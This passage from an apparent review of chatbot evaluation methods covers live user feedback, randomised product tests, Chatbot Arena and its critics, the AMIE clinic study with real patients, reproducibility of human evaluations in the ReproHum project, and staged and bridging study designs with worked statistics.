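| From nurse practitioners | 142 | 16.9% |
| From patient flow coordinators | 48 | 68.8% |
| Written by GPT-4.1 mini | 554 | 25.5% |
| Written by GPT-4o mini | 324 | 46.6% |

These figures don't show what share of all answers disappointed people. The true share would be 10% if dissatisfied staff were 4.5 times as likely to click as satisfied staff, but 50% if satisfied staff were twice as likely to click. The sample was also uneven, because residents (doctors in training) used the system often but seldom rated it, while registered nurses rated it much more often than most.

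The comparison between the two models is more reliable, but not reliable enough to act on. If dissatisfied staff were 4.5 times as likely as satisfied staff to click, regardless of which model had answered, the true rates would be about 7% and 16%, and GPT-4.1 mini would still be ahead. The gap is also far too large to be due to chance. But Unell and colleagues don't report assigning questions to the models at random, so GPT-4o mini may have had harder questions or stricter users.

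They mainly wanted to predict a thumbs-down before the system had written its answer. They trained a simple statistical model on early feedback, then tested it week by week for four and a half months, adding each week's ratings to the training data. It reached an AUC of 0.719, where 0.5 is guessing. It reached 0.618 using only the text of the question, and 0.715 using only the person's job, their department and the language model. Who was asking was therefore a better predictor than what they asked, at least with so few ratings to learn from.

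In the cardiology department, physicians rejected nine of the ten answers they rated, and nurse practitioners rejected one of 40. One physician complained of false information, and another said a summary had left out the patient's pacemaker. Unell and colleagues suggest that nurse practitioners may need only an overview. The nurse practitioners may also have missed errors that a cardiologist would catch, and a thumbs-up doesn't show whether an answer was correct or only convincing. The physicians' ten ratings could also have come from just two or three people.

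### Drafts, outcomes and randomised product tests

The company can also learn from the behaviour of people who never click a rating button. If its staff use a chatbot to draft replies to customers, it can record whether they send each draft unchanged, edit it or delete it. Edits are more informative than a thumbs-up or thumbs-down because they show what someone thought was wrong, but the amount of editing is a poor measure of how serious the problem was. Correcting "£16" to "£61" changes only two characters but prevents a serious mistake, while rewriting a stiff greeting may change 20 words. Employees may also send a draft unchanged because they were too busy to read it.

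Outcomes are a more direct measure of what the company wants. It could count how many customers contact it again about the same bill within 30 days, or how many disputes end in the right refund. These counts include people who would never fill in a questionnaire, but they also depend on things other than the chatbot, such as how long the call centre's queue is that month.

A randomised product test, often called an A/B test, randomly assigns customers to chatbot A or chatbot B, so that most of those other influences, such as a price rise or a busy week, affect both groups. The Let's Go organisers had only one phone line and rotated their systems in two-day blocks instead, which protects the comparison less well if callers' needs change between blocks.

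Small differences take many customers to detect. For a reasonable chance (80%) of finding a real difference at the usual 5% significance level, a common approximation is:

*customers per chatbot ≈ 16 × p × (1 − p) / d²*

Here *p* is the average success rate and *d* is the difference. If A resolves 70% of disputes and B 72%, the company needs about 8,200 customers for each chatbot. If B resolves 80%, the company needs about 300 for each. A large phone company may handle 8,200 disputes in a week, but a small charity may never have that many.

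Random assignment doesn't help if the company measures the wrong thing. A short chat may mean that the customer got a quick answer or that they gave up. A chatbot that makes it hard to reach a human will reduce transfers to staff, which looks like success. The company also has to count everyone it assigned, including those who left early, or it will repeat GIVE-1's problem of missing ratings. And if a supplier updates the model behind A during the test, the company will have compared B with a mixture of two systems.

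### Public voting sites

On Chatbot Arena, a visitor types a question, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site turns the votes into ratings like those used in chess. On the usual scale, a 100-point lead means that voters prefer the higher-rated model about 64% of the time, and a 20-point lead means about 53%.

This does not quite meet the datasheet's definition of a real-life situation, since nobody would be looking at two anonymous answers if the site weren't collecting votes. But visitors choose their own questions, unlike recruited testers with a set task. Some presumably bring real problems, and others come just to compare the models. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) lists the variety of self-written questions and the hidden model names as strengths of the site. It also warns that developers can tune models to the formats and topics popular there.

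*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025), the best-known critique of Chatbot Arena, found that a few companies had tested many unreleased versions of a model on the site and could publish only the best result. Meta had tested 27 before it released Llama 4. If 27 versions were equally good and each score had a random error of about 10 points, the highest score would on average be 20 points too high.

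Singh and colleagues also found that the site showed companies' closed models more often than open ones and removed fewer of them, so the developers of closed models received more of the visitors' questions and votes. In the researchers' experiments, even limited extra data from the site improved a model's result by up to 112% on ArenaHard, a test made from the site's questions. Removing models also made the rankings less reliable.

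The site's operators disputed parts of the analysis, replying that any developer may test unreleased models, that one developer submitting more versions does not make the site unfair to others, and that they publish scores only for models the public can use. Earlier, after complaints about Llama 4, they had acknowledged that Meta should have made it clearer that the high-scoring version was tuned to human preferences, and had changed their rules.

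Fresh votes after release address part of the criticism, since the score of a version that won by luck will fall. They don't help if the winning version really does please this site's visitors more but is no better elsewhere. Its score will stay high because the votes accurately reflect those visitors' preferences.

*Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) goes further and concludes that such leaderboards measure how persuasive answers are to typical users with typical questions. That seems too strong, because a voter who asks for working code can run it, but it is fair for questions whose answers voters can't check. The phone company should also be cautious because voters choose before anyone knows whether a refund would arrive.

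### A medical chatbot at a Boston clinic

Google's medical chatbot AMIE had already done very well with patient actors. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026) tested it with real patients at a large primary care practice in Boston between April and November 2025. One hundred adults with urgent care appointments chatted with AMIE by text up to five days before their visit. It asked about their symptoms and history, then suggested possible diagnoses to discuss at the visit. The primary care provider (a physician, resident or nurse practitioner) received the transcript and a summary.

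A physician watched every conversation with AMIE and could stop it for any of four reasons: a risk of someone being harmed, serious distress, possible clinical harm from the conversation, or the patient's request. None needed to be stopped. This is reassuring but doesn't rule out rare dangers, because if 3% of conversations needed stopping, a run of 100 without one would still happen about 5% of the time. The supervisors spoke up in three cases, to check for a possible emergency, explain when to seek urgent help, and correct AMIE's error in treating a past operation as still to come.

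Eight weeks after the visits, three physicians read the records of the 98 patients who had attended and settled on a final diagnosis for each. AMIE's list included that diagnosis in 88 cases (90%), placing it among the first three suggestions in 75% of cases and at the top in 56%. Only 46 of the final diagnoses were supported by a laboratory result, scan or other test. Many minor complaints clear up on their own, so for some patients the final diagnosis was the provider's judgement on the day of the visit.

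Physicians also compared AMIE's diagnoses and plans with the providers' without being told which was which. They found no significant difference in the quality of the diagnoses or in the appropriateness and safety of the plans. They rated the providers' plans more practical (top rating in 91 cases, against 73 for AMIE's) and more cost-effective (86 against 66).

The providers had an advantage in this comparison because they could examine the patient and read the medical record as well as AMIE's transcript. To hide the source of each plan, the researchers had a language model rewrite all the plans in one format. The physicians still guessed the source in 84% of cases, and they were right in 59% of all cases, or about 70% of their guesses.

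Every patient used AMIE, so the study can't show whether it made the visits better. The providers' opinions don't settle this either, because there was no informative answer for more than half of the 98 visits. Providers returned questionnaires for 60 visits, and in 16 of those they said they had not had a chance to read AMIE's material. They called it helpful in 33 of the other 44 (75%).

### How the study changed the visits

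The patients and their symptoms were real, but Brodeur and colleagues had to change the situation considerably to make it safe and workable. They accepted only English-speaking existing patients of the practice who had a single complaint and did not need emergency care. They excluded pregnancy and mental health problems. During the study the practice scheduled 1,452 urgent care visits. The researchers obtained verbal consent from 140 eligible people, of whom 114 started a conversation and 100 finished.

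Participants also needed a laptop or desktop computer, because the supervising physician watched through screen sharing. Ruling out mobile phones probably removed many of the short, distracted messages that a chatbot would get in ordinary use. It may also have affected who took part. People over 60 made more than half of the practice's urgent care visits, but 51% of the participants were under 50. The researchers offered $25 for the conversation and raised this to $50 when recruitment was slow.

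Despite the screening, two patients asked for help with something other than the complaint on file, which an actor following a script would not have done. One concern was related to pregnancy and the other to mental health, and the researchers had to exclude both conversations.

Patients knew that a physician was watching, so they may have been more cooperative than they would have been alone, and less likely to argue with AMIE about something they had read online. As soon as the chat ended, the same physician talked to them, addressed their worries and corrected any mistakes. This debrief was right for safety, but patients rated AMIE only after it. Their ratings, and the improvement in their attitudes to AI after the session, therefore partly reflect a conversation with a doctor.

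After 50 conversations, the team also switched the chatbot's underlying model from Gemini 2.5 Pro to the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash because the system had become slow. They expected little loss of quality, but the 90% figure still combines two versions of AMIE. In a commercial service, users might never learn of such a switch.

### Patients compared with patient actors

In the main earlier study, *Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence* (Tu, Schaekermann and colleagues, 2025), actors played 159 cases to both AMIE and primary care physicians over text chat. The actors rated AMIE higher than the physicians on 25 of 26 measures. The exception was acknowledging mistakes, which the actors could judge in only 46 cases.

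Brodeur and colleagues used many of the same questions, including a patient questionnaire from Britain's General Medical Council. However, the Boston patients could also answer "not sure" to questions that were yes-or-no in the actors' version, which is reproduced in the preprint *Towards Conversational Diagnostic AI* (2024).

| Measure | Boston patients' ratings of AMIE | Compared with actors' ratings |
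|---|---|---|
| Politeness, putting people at ease, listening, explaining | High | Similar |
| Understanding and addressing concerns, empathy, care for the patient's welfare | Mostly favourable | Lower |
| Keeping information confidential, honesty and trustworthiness | Fewer than half agreed | Lower |
| Involving the patient in decisions, providing treatment | Lower than for politeness or listening | Not a fair comparison, because AMIE had to leave these to the provider |
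| Willingness to use it again | Most were willing | Broadly similar |

The drop in trust is the most useful result here. An actor loses nothing if an invented medical history leaks, so acting is a poor way to test whether people trust a chatbot with their information. The patients' lower ratings for empathy could have a similar cause, since an actor with a script isn't frightened. Physicians who read the Boston conversations also rated them higher than the patients did on all four measures of concerns, empathy and welfare, so expert ratings of transcripts can't replace ratings from the patients themselves.

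AMIE's lead over physicians is harder to compare, because the Boston patients did not rate their providers on these questions. The earlier lead may have depended partly on making physicians type. In *Towards Expert-level Medical AI for Real-time Video Consultations*, Nagda, Lee and colleagues (2026) let physicians talk to actors over a video link, though with the physicians' cameras off. The actors preferred the physicians for rapport and partnership, and a newer AMIE for assessing and explaining the problem.

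Diagnosis looked easier with actors. In the same study, the text version of AMIE put the right diagnosis first in 90% of cases and among the first three in 97%, compared with 56% and 75% in Boston. The newer AMIE used a stronger model, which may explain some of this gap, but the cases also had a known answer and an actor trained to supply the relevant symptoms. Management plans show a similar pattern. In *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management*, which used simulated visits, physicians did not outperform AMIE in any domain, whereas in Boston the providers' plans were more practical and cheaper.

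Since the versions of AMIE differed, nobody can say how much of each change came from replacing actors with patients. Using a model with the same name in both settings may not solve this problem. In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) sent identical test questions to seven systems through programming access, which researchers normally use, and through the chat websites that the public uses. Scores were on average 3.4 percentage points higher through programming access. On one test of common sense, Claude Sonnet 4.6 led Claude Haiku 4.5 by 5.1 points through programming access but trailed it by 0.7 points on the website.

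Copying the websites' known hidden instructions did not eliminate the difference, and the companies may have been running slightly different models on the websites and through the API. Although no people rated anything in this study, it shows that a laboratory evaluation through an API and a live evaluation on a website may test different systems under the same name.

### Ehud Reiter's case for measuring impact

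Ehud Reiter, a computer scientist at the University of Aberdeen, argues that researchers should measure the real-world impact of language systems far more often. In *We Should Evaluate Real-World Impact* (2025), he surveyed the main archive of papers on language processing and estimated that about 0.1% of them evaluate such impact. Most of those describe it only briefly and concentrate on automatic scores. He believes that taking impact seriously would make the technology more useful and speed its adoption. The problem is milder in medicine, but Unell and colleagues cite a review of 519 evaluations of language models in health care, of which only 5% used data from real patient care.

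Reiter's own work on letters urging smokers to quit is good evidence for his position. The letters used each smoker's answers to a questionnaire, so there was good reason to expect them to work better than a standard letter. In a trial with about 2,500 smokers, they were no more effective, and ratings of the letters could not have revealed this.

The trial also illustrates the objection that real-use evaluation is too expensive. It took 20 months and about £75,000 to test one system, and the result was negative. In Boston, seven physicians took turns supervising 100 conversations, and a panel of eight, including some of the same physicians, then did the rating. Few university groups could pay for that much physician time. Evaluation costs much less when a service already exists and records its outcomes anyway, as the phone company's does, so the objection applies mainly to researchers who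 have no product.

Ethics is a more serious obstacle, because bad advice can harm a real patient but not a tester with an invented illness. Brodeur and colleagues obtained written consent, told patients that refusing would not affect their care, and paused after the first ten to review every transcript. They also excluded groups for whom a mistake seemed most dangerous or for whom nobody had tested AMIE. These exclusions protected people but left the hardest cases unstudied. AMIE never had to send a Boston patient to an emergency department, so the trial does not show whether it would do so reliably.

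Consent is less clear in ordinary product tests. Companies can assign visitors to different chatbots without telling them, and few people would mind if the chatbots differed only in how they worded a greeting. But if a company suspects that one chatbot gives wrong advice about debts, assigning customers at random knowingly exposes some of them to that risk. The company could reduce the risk by starting with a small share of customers, having staff check any answer that involves money, and deciding in advance what would end the test. Those checks make the live setting less natural, as the supervision in Boston did.

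Critics also point to weak control, and they are right about live studies without a comparison group. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) describes a deployed system's behaviour as the joint result of the model, the software around it and the context of use. A change in outcomes could come from any of them. But customers deal with all three at once, which is also a reason to measure them together. Random assignment can show whether changing the chatbot changed the outcome, though it can't show why.

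The objection that has gained the most force is that results arrive slowly. The Boston team needed eight months to recruit and observe 100 patients, and then followed each for eight weeks. They published in March 2026, and by August Nagda and colleagues were testing a version of AMIE that ran on Gemini 3 models. A hospital reading the Boston results would be considering a chatbot that its makers had already replaced. The phone company can avoid some of this delay by measuring continuously. If it keeps a small random share of customers on the old version after each update, it can see within weeks whether the new one leads to fewer repeat complaints.

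## What happens when an evaluation is repeated elsewhere

When results differ between a laboratory and a live service, part of the difference might have appeared even if the setting had stayed the same, because different groups of people rate texts differently. Suppose the phone company's chatbot A scores 3.9 in the quiet room and 3.6 on the website. That gap is little evidence of an effect of the setting if another team, using the same instructions in a second quiet room, would have got 3.5. To judge the effect of a setting, researchers need to know how much results vary when a team tries to repeat an evaluation without changing anything.

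The ReproHum project, led by Anya Belz, set out to measure this for human evaluations of language systems. It planned to pick published evaluations and have two research groups repeat each one.

### Finding evaluations to repeat

Belz, Thomson and colleagues (2023) report in *Missing Information, Unresponsive Authors, Experimental Flaws* that most of the human evaluations they examined could not be repeated. They found 177 papers from 2018 to 2022 that contained the phrases "human evaluation" and "participants". They excluded papers that only discussed human evaluation, long-running studies, studies that needed specialists such as doctors, and any that would cost more than about $2,000 in payments to evaluators. Fewer than 5% of the remaining 116 papers gave enough public information for someone else to repeat the evaluation.

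The team then wrote to all 116 papers' authors and got replies for 45 papers (39%). For 20 of these, the authors could supply enough information to continue. Many of the other authors had been graduate students who had since moved on, and nobody had kept the files. After several more rounds of questions, the team had the full details of 20 experiments from 15 papers.

They chose six of these and found flaws in five while preparing to run them. (Reiter (2023), in *Unresponsive Authors and Experimental Flaws*, says all of them had flaws.) The flaws included published figures that made systems look better or worse than they were, items that stayed in a fixed order because the randomisation had failed, and attention checks that only some participants had to pass. In one case, the researchers had used a preferred participant's judgements instead of averaging everyone's.

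A faithful repeat copies such flaws. If system A's texts always came first in the original study, they would also come first in the repeat, and both studies could produce the same biased result. The ReproHum team therefore decided instead to correct and standardise each experiment, have two groups run it, and compare the two new runs with each other.

Of the 116 papers in the search, 37 left the type of evaluator unclear, 59 the number of evaluators and 15 the number of judgements. About half therefore gave the number of evaluators, close to the 55% that van der Lee and colleagues found among papers from 2018. Of the 28 experiments that the search team examined in detail, one had a practice session and none was known to have had a training session.

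Belz and colleagues did not count how many papers described where evaluators worked or in what conditions. Readers can sometimes infer the setting from the type of evaluator. Of the 79 papers that named the type, 47 used crowdworkers, who normally work wherever they like. When a paper describes the raters only as "students", readers have to guess whether the students worked in a supervised room or at home.

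### Matching the conditions

Teams that repeat evaluations have mostly reported their results through a series of shared tasks, in which groups work on a common problem and compare results at a workshop. The series ran as ReproGen in 2021 and 2022 and as ReproNLP from 2023. *The 2022 Reprogen Shared Task On Reproducibility Of Evaluations In NLG* (Belz, Shimorina and colleagues, 2022) had only five repeats to analyse. The number grew after ReproHum's partners joined.

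The teams used the Human Evaluation Datasheet to check that the original and the repeat had the same properties. In 2023 the organisers tried to settle every unclear detail of the originals. By 2024 they had given this up as unachievable and argued that an evaluation should be robust to minor differences anyway. When a detail was missing, both teams repeating the experiment used the same agreed substitute.

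In *QRA++*, Belz (2025) selects 18 of the datasheet's questions to define when two experiments count as having the same conditions. They cover, for example, the number of evaluators, their expertise and training, and the exact wording of the rating question. They leave out where evaluators worked, how much their surroundings varied, and when and how fast they had to work. A supervised session and a home session could therefore count as having the same conditions. The omission is surprising because Belz takes her definitions from metrology, the science of measurement, where a strict repeat requires the same location and a short interval. She acknowledges that there is no objective basis yet for choosing the questions and treats the list as a way to set how strict the comparison is.

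### The corrected coefficient of variation

Researchers used to decide for themselves whether a repeat had "succeeded", and could reach opposite verdicts on similar differences. Belz, Popović and Mille (2022), in *Quantified Reproducibility Assessment of NLP Results*, proposed a single number instead. The coefficient of variation (CV) is the standard deviation of a set of scores divided by their mean. With only two or three scores it tends to come out too small, so they correct it twice:

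*corrected CV = 100 × (1 + 1/(4n)) × (s / c) / |m|*

Here *n* is the number of scores, *m* their mean and *s* their sample standard deviation. The factor *c* corrects the standard deviation and is √(2/(n − 1)) × Γ(n/2) / Γ((n − 1)/2), where Γ is the gamma function. It is about 0.798 for two scores and 0.886 for three.

Their example is PASS, a program that writes football match reports. In the original evaluation, 20 people gave its reports an average of 5.64 out of 7 for clarity. A second team showed the same reports to different people and got 6.30. Since the scale starts at 1, the calculation first subtracts 1 from both scores:

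*shifted scores: 4.64 and 5.30, so m = 4.97*

*s = 0.66 / √2 ≈ 0.467, and s / c ≈ 0.467 / 0.798 ≈ 0.585*

*corrected CV = 100 × 1.125 × 0.585 / 4.97 ≈ 13.2*

With two scores, *s* is the gap between them divided by √2 (about 1.41). The two corrections together multiply *s* by about 1.41, so the result is very nearly the gap as a percentage of the mean.

Without the shift, the result would be 11.0. If the researchers had labelled the same seven points 0 to 6, it would have been 13.2, even though nobody's opinion had changed. Starting every scale at zero removes this effect of the labels.

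The corrected coefficient of variation (CV) still depends on which end of the scale counts as zero. The PASS evaluators also guessed which team's supporters each report was for, and were right 91% of the time in the original and 96.75% in the repeat. These figures give a corrected CV of 6.1, the lowest, and so the best, of the three measures, and the researchers concluded that this two-way choice was more reproducible than the seven-point ratings. But if the same results are expressed as error rates, 9% and 3.25%, the corrected CV is 94. The corrected CV is safest for comparing scores in the same part of similar scales.

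### Agreement on scores and agreement on systems

A repeated evaluation can produce different scores and still rank the same system higher. The shared tasks therefore also report the proportion of pairs of systems that both evaluations rank in the same order. Two random orderings would agree on about half the pairs, so 50% agreement is no better than chance.

Belz and Thomson (2024), in *The 2024 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP*, report that ReproHum partners carried out 14 repeats of nine experiments. Belz and Thomson call a corrected coefficient of variation (CV) of up to about 10 good, 10 to 30 medium and anything higher poor. They based these bands on the results of earlier repeats. The table compares each repeat with the original and gives two figures where two teams repeated the experiment.

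| What people judged | Evaluators per repeat | Average corrected CV | Pairs of systems in the same order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity of texts written from data | 60 | 3.4 | 12 of 15 |
| Whether paraphrases kept the meaning | 180; 180 | 3.4; 6.6 | 6 of 6; 6 of 6 |
| Ease of understanding simplified medical texts | 40 | 6.0 | 6 of 6 |
| Social acceptability of statements about headlines | 42 | 10.5 | 2 of 3 |
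| Fluency of texts from controllable generators | 96; 90 | 34.6; 14.6 | 2 of 4; 2 of 4 |
| Fluency of scientific definitions | 2; 2 | 20.5; 40.6 | 3 of 3; 3 of 3 |
| Coverage of fact-checking explanations | 3; 3 | 18.5; 32.6 | 3 of 3; 1 of 3 |
| Informativeness of meeting summaries | 4; 4 | 52.1; 70.5 | 12 of 21; 18 of 21 |
| Number of repetitions in texts written from data | 2 | 149.7 | 11 of 15 |

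In total, the last column shows that 87 of 113 pairs (77%) were in the original order when the evaluations were repeated, though 42 of those pairs come from the meeting summaries.

A repeated evaluation often matches the original in its scores or its ranking but not both. Both teams that repeated the test of scientific definitions got lower scores for all three systems, but the systems were far apart in the original (3.71, 3.20 and 2.33 out of 4) and kept their order. The clarity scores barely changed, but three pairs of text sets changed order because all six sets had scored between 4.90 and 5.42 out of 7. With the meeting summaries, the team whose scores were closer to the original scores agreed less with the original ranking.

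Counting pairs ignores the size of a difference. In the headline experiment, the two systems in the unconfirmed pair had tied at 74.66% in the original, so any gap in the repeat counted as a failure. On a second measure, overall quality, the repeat reversed the order of all three pairs of the same systems, according to Belz, even though all 18 properties matched.

### Which evaluations repeated well

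Belz and Thomson noticed that scores were more reproducible with more evaluators and simpler judgements. The clearest failure was a task in which two people counted repetitions. The original annotators, who had built the systems, found 79 in one system's texts, and the new ones found 156. The average coefficient of variation, 149.7, exaggerates the problem because three of the six original counts were zero, and any pair with one zero gets 199.4, whether the other count is 1 or 100. Even so, the larger counts roughly doubled.

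The original versions of the four experiments with the lowest figures were all crowdsourced. But these experiments also had at least 40 evaluators in each repeat, so their results don't show that uncontrolled surroundings do no harm. The four experiments with two to four evaluators did worse on scores. With 180 people, the effects of noisy rooms largely average out. A shared bias might not, and two crowds could agree closely with each other while a laboratory study or a live trial gave a different answer.

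*ReproHum #0087-01* (2024), which reports one of the repeat evaluations of fact-checking explanations, links the field's poor record to ill-defined criteria and too little training of evaluators. Both could plausibly add noise, but a repeat can still agree with the original when the criterion is muddled. One experiment asked for a single "readability" rating that also covered grammar and clarity. When a team in Bucharest repeated it, the systems ranked in the same order and the corrected CV was 4.8.

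### Separating the setting from other causes

The properties on the datasheet cannot explain why two repeats of one experiment disagree, since both teams kept them the same. Belz and Thomson suggest that the results may differ because of which evaluators each team happened to recruit and how well it ran the experiment. Thomson, Reiter and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving Stances on Reproducibility*, add the choice of texts as a possible cause, though the ReproHum teams generally reused the original outputs.

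Sometimes the scores suggest which of these causes is responsible. In the meeting experiment, the reference summaries averaged 4.70 out of 5 in the original and 4.60 in one repeat, but 2.40 in the other. Ordinary differences in leniency are probably too small to explain this. Even if annotators differed as much as the three in Sadab and Sakhawat's emoji study, who differed a great deal, two panels of four would typically be only about half a point apart. The low-scoring panel also wasn't uniformly strict, since it gave one system 3.00, close to that system's original 3.15. Perhaps its members struggled to check summaries against transcripts many pages long, or perhaps something went wrong in running the study, but the scores alone aren't enough to tell.

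For the fact-checking explanations, there is direct evidence of an error. Both teams recalculated the published averages from the original evaluators' raw answers, and their results differed from the published figures and from each other. Some of the disagreement in that row of the table may therefore have arisen after the evaluators had finished.

None of the studies shows how much of the disagreement comes from the setting, because each repeat changed the evaluators, the research group and the date at the same time. Even where the original and the repeat both recorded "place of own choosing", the places may have differed. ReproHum's original design would have varied the evaluators, their number and the difficulty of the task in successive rounds, but not the place, so it would not have answered the question either.

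Researchers can trace differences to their causes when they have enough repeats that differ in known ways. Belz shows this with eight runs of an automatic essay-marking experiment, scored without human evaluators. The average corrected coefficient of variation was 8.7 for four runs that shared the same test data and random seed, and 14.9 for four that did not. Nobody has a comparable set of human evaluations that differ in setting.

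The evidence also covers a narrow range of evaluations. ReproHum excluded studies that were expensive or needed specialist evaluators at the start, and 26 of the 28 experiments it examined in detail collected opinions about texts rather than measuring their effects. *With a Little Help from the Authors* (2023) describes a repeat that had to be cut to one of the original's two language pairs because of which skilled annotators were available. Authors who kept their files may also have run more careful experiments than those who didn't reply. If so, typical evaluations would repeat less well than these.

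Still, the repeats give a rough yardstick for the comparisons of settings in earlier sections, most of which ran each setting only once. When Iskender and colleagues moved their summary ratings from the laboratory to the crowd, the median for overall quality rose from 3.31 to 3.71 out of 5, a corrected CV of about 16. When other teams repeated evaluations without meaning to change the setting, the corrected CV was 13 for the PASS evaluation and 20 to 40 for the ratings of scientific definitions. Ratings from a second laboratory might therefore have differed from the first laboratory's by as much as the crowd's did.

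## Choosing, combining and adjusting for settings

A result from one setting may not hold in another, so researchers need a setting that suits their decision. The phone company may want to know which of its two chatbots is better, whether either is safe to release, or whether customers do better with a chatbot than without one. No single setting works well for all three questions.

### Matching the setting to the decision

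Choosing between two versions of a chatbot requires a fair comparison, and the absolute scores hardly matter. If one version is much better than the other, ratings from a laboratory or a carefully screened crowd are often enough. Relying on those ratings is riskier if the versions differ in something that testers tolerate and customers may not, such as the number of questions the chatbot asks. In that case, the company should randomly assign each customer on its website to one of the two versions.

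Safety is harder to test on the website, because serious errors are rare and each one can harm somebody. If a chatbot gets through *n* conversations without a serious error, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. The company would need about 3,000 conversations without a serious error to rule out a rate above one in 1,000. It can find faults sooner in designed situations, where testers play customers who can't pay or whose account a fraudster has taken over.

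Ordinary conversations also give people little chance to compare chatbots on safety. For *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) recruited 23,404 people through Prolific to talk to two unnamed models at once about a topic of their choice. People declared a tie in 10% of comparisons when asked which model was better overall, but in 65% when asked about trust, ethics and safety. The researchers recommend special scenarios for such qualities.

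To find out whether its chatbot helps customers at all, a company has to compare people who have access to it with people who don't, on an outcome such as getting the right refund. The most direct way is to give randomly chosen website visitors access to the chatbot. The next best is a simulated situation with a control group, as in the British trial of medical chatbots.

The table gives typical values, and individual studies can differ a lot.

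| Setting | Control | Realism | Cost | Sample size | Risk to users | Typical bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | High | Low | High per person | Tens | Low | Testers are unusually patient and attentive |
| Place of own choosing | Low to medium | Low | Low per person | Tens to hundreds | Low | Some ratings are careless or machine-written |
| Designed situation | Medium to high | Medium | Medium | Tens to over 1,000 | Low | Invented problems are too clear |
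| Model-simulated users | High | Low to medium | Very low | Thousands | None | Simulated users are too cooperative |
| Live evaluation | Low to medium | High | Low for an existing service, otherwise high | Hundreds to many thousands | Highest | Dissatisfied users leave without rating |

### Weighing realism against cost

In *Rethinking Model Evaluation as Narrowing the Socio-Technical Gap*, Liao and Xiao (2023) argue that researchers should choose evaluation methods by weighing realism against cost. They distinguish two kinds of realism: how closely a test matches the way people will use the system, and whether it measures what those people need. Their example is a system that summarises old emails and chats to help someone write the next message. Without knowing when and how someone will use a summary, raters can judge whether it is fluent but can't easily judge whether it helps with the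 next message. Describing the situation to raters would make their ratings more realistic at little cost.

Liao and Xiao accept low-cost methods for discarding weak versions early and for first academic work on a new technique, but they consider it irresponsible for an organisation to make a system widely available after low-cost tests alone. They also want researchers to check low-cost methods against realistic ones, but leave open how to define cost and when a lower-cost method is good enough.

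Both later worked on van der Maden and colleagues' interviews with product builders. One interviewee said that an evaluation strategy should be "proportional to what is at stake", which partly answers the open question. The interviews also revealed a problem beyond realism and cost. Teams collected evaluation data but often couldn't work out whether to change the prompt, the document search or the model. A live trial may show that customers are unhappy with a chatbot, but the company may still need controlled tests that change one part at a time to find out why.

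### Staged testing

In staged testing, a system has to pass a controlled test that takes few resources before it moves to a more realistic and riskier one. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026) recommends this for software. For a database, the stages are a mathematical model, a simulator, a replay of recorded traffic and finally a "canary deployment", a release to a small share of users. The paper also suggests choosing each next test by how much uncertainty it would remove for the resources it takes, and requiring strong, independent evidence where wrongly accepting a system could cause serious harm.

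The phone company could proceed like this:

1. Run simulated billing disputes and fix the obvious faults.
2. Have testers work through invented bills, including the hard cases, and compare the results with pass marks set in advance.
3. Give the chatbot to 1% of customers, under close supervision by staff.
4. Randomly assign customers to the remaining versions in large numbers.

The pass mark at each stage should be a minimum standard that more than one system can meet. In the Spoken Dialog Challenge, the system that did best with testers came second with the public, so advancing only the testers' top system would have eliminated the one that did best with the public. Each stage can also reject a good system by chance. A system with a 90% chance of passing each of three independent stages has only a 73% chance of passing all three.

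Another weakness of pass marks is that some settings raise every system's scores. The company can reduce this problem by including its current help page or an older chatbot at every stage and requiring new versions to beat it.

### Bridging studies

A bridging study tests the same systems in two settings to find out whether results from the cheaper setting carry over to the other. Suppose chatbot A leads B by 0.5 points with paid testers in a quiet room but trails by 0.1 with customers at home. Both the people and the place have changed, so the company can't tell which explains the reversal. To separate their effects, it needs to test both groups in both places.

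| A's lead over B | Quiet room | Home | Change from room to home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid testers | 0.5 | 0.4 | −0.1 |
| Customers | 0.1 | −0.1 | −0.2 |
| Change from testers to customers | −0.4 | −0.5 | |

Moving from the room to home reduces A's lead by 0.15, averaged over both groups of people, and replacing testers with customers reduces it by 0.45, averaged over both places. Together these account for the whole drop of 0.6. The company would do better to spend its money on recruiting customers than on making the room resemble a living room.

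The company should randomly assign the people in each group to a place and give everyone the same invented bills. If only the customers brought their own bills, the company couldn't separate the effect of who they are from the effect of having a real problem. It could measure the effect of having a real problem in a separate comparison, by randomly assigning some customers to use an invented bill and others to use their own.

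Bridging studies need large samples. By the approximation for randomised product tests, detecting a 10-point difference around a success rate of 75% takes about 300 people per chatbot, or 600 in all. Detecting a 10-point change in that difference between two settings takes about 600 people per chatbot in each setting, or 2,400 in all. Adding a small live sample to a large laboratory study can only reveal big changes. With 100 customers per chatbot, the live difference alone has a margin of error of about 12 points.

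### Fitting a mixed model

If researchers record the conditions of every rating, they can analyse both settings together. A mixed model estimates the effects of interest while allowing for variation among evaluators and texts:

*rating = β₀ + β₁ × B + β₂ × web + β₃ × (B × web) + evaluator + text + residual*

*B* is 1 for ratings of chatbot B and 0 for chatbot A. *Web* is 1 for ratings from the website and 0 for those from the quiet room. The evaluator and text terms are random effects, the equivalent of random facets in generalizability theory. *How to Run Linear Mixed Effects Analysis for Pairwise Comparisons?* explains that the model needs a random effect for texts as well as for people, because researchers usually want a conclusion about all texts of a certain kind.

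Suppose the estimates are β₀ = 3.9, β₁ = −0.5, β₂ = −0.4 and β₃ = +0.6.

| | Quiet room | Website |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot A | β₀ = 3.9 | β₀ + β₂ = 3.5 |
| Chatbot B | β₀ + β₁ = 3.4 | β₀ + β₁ + β₂ + β₃ = 3.6 |
| B's lead | β₁ = −0.5 | β₁ + β₃ = +0.1 |

β₁ is B's lead in the quiet room only, and it is easy to misread as B's lead in general. β₃ is the system-by-setting term. If it were zero, B would trail by 0.5 in both places.

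With an estimate of 0.1 and a standard error of 0.25, β₃ is not significantly different from zero, but its 95% interval runs from about −0.4 to 0.6, so B could still be ahead on the website. The company should decide beforehand how large a change would alter its choice, then check whether the interval excludes a change that large.

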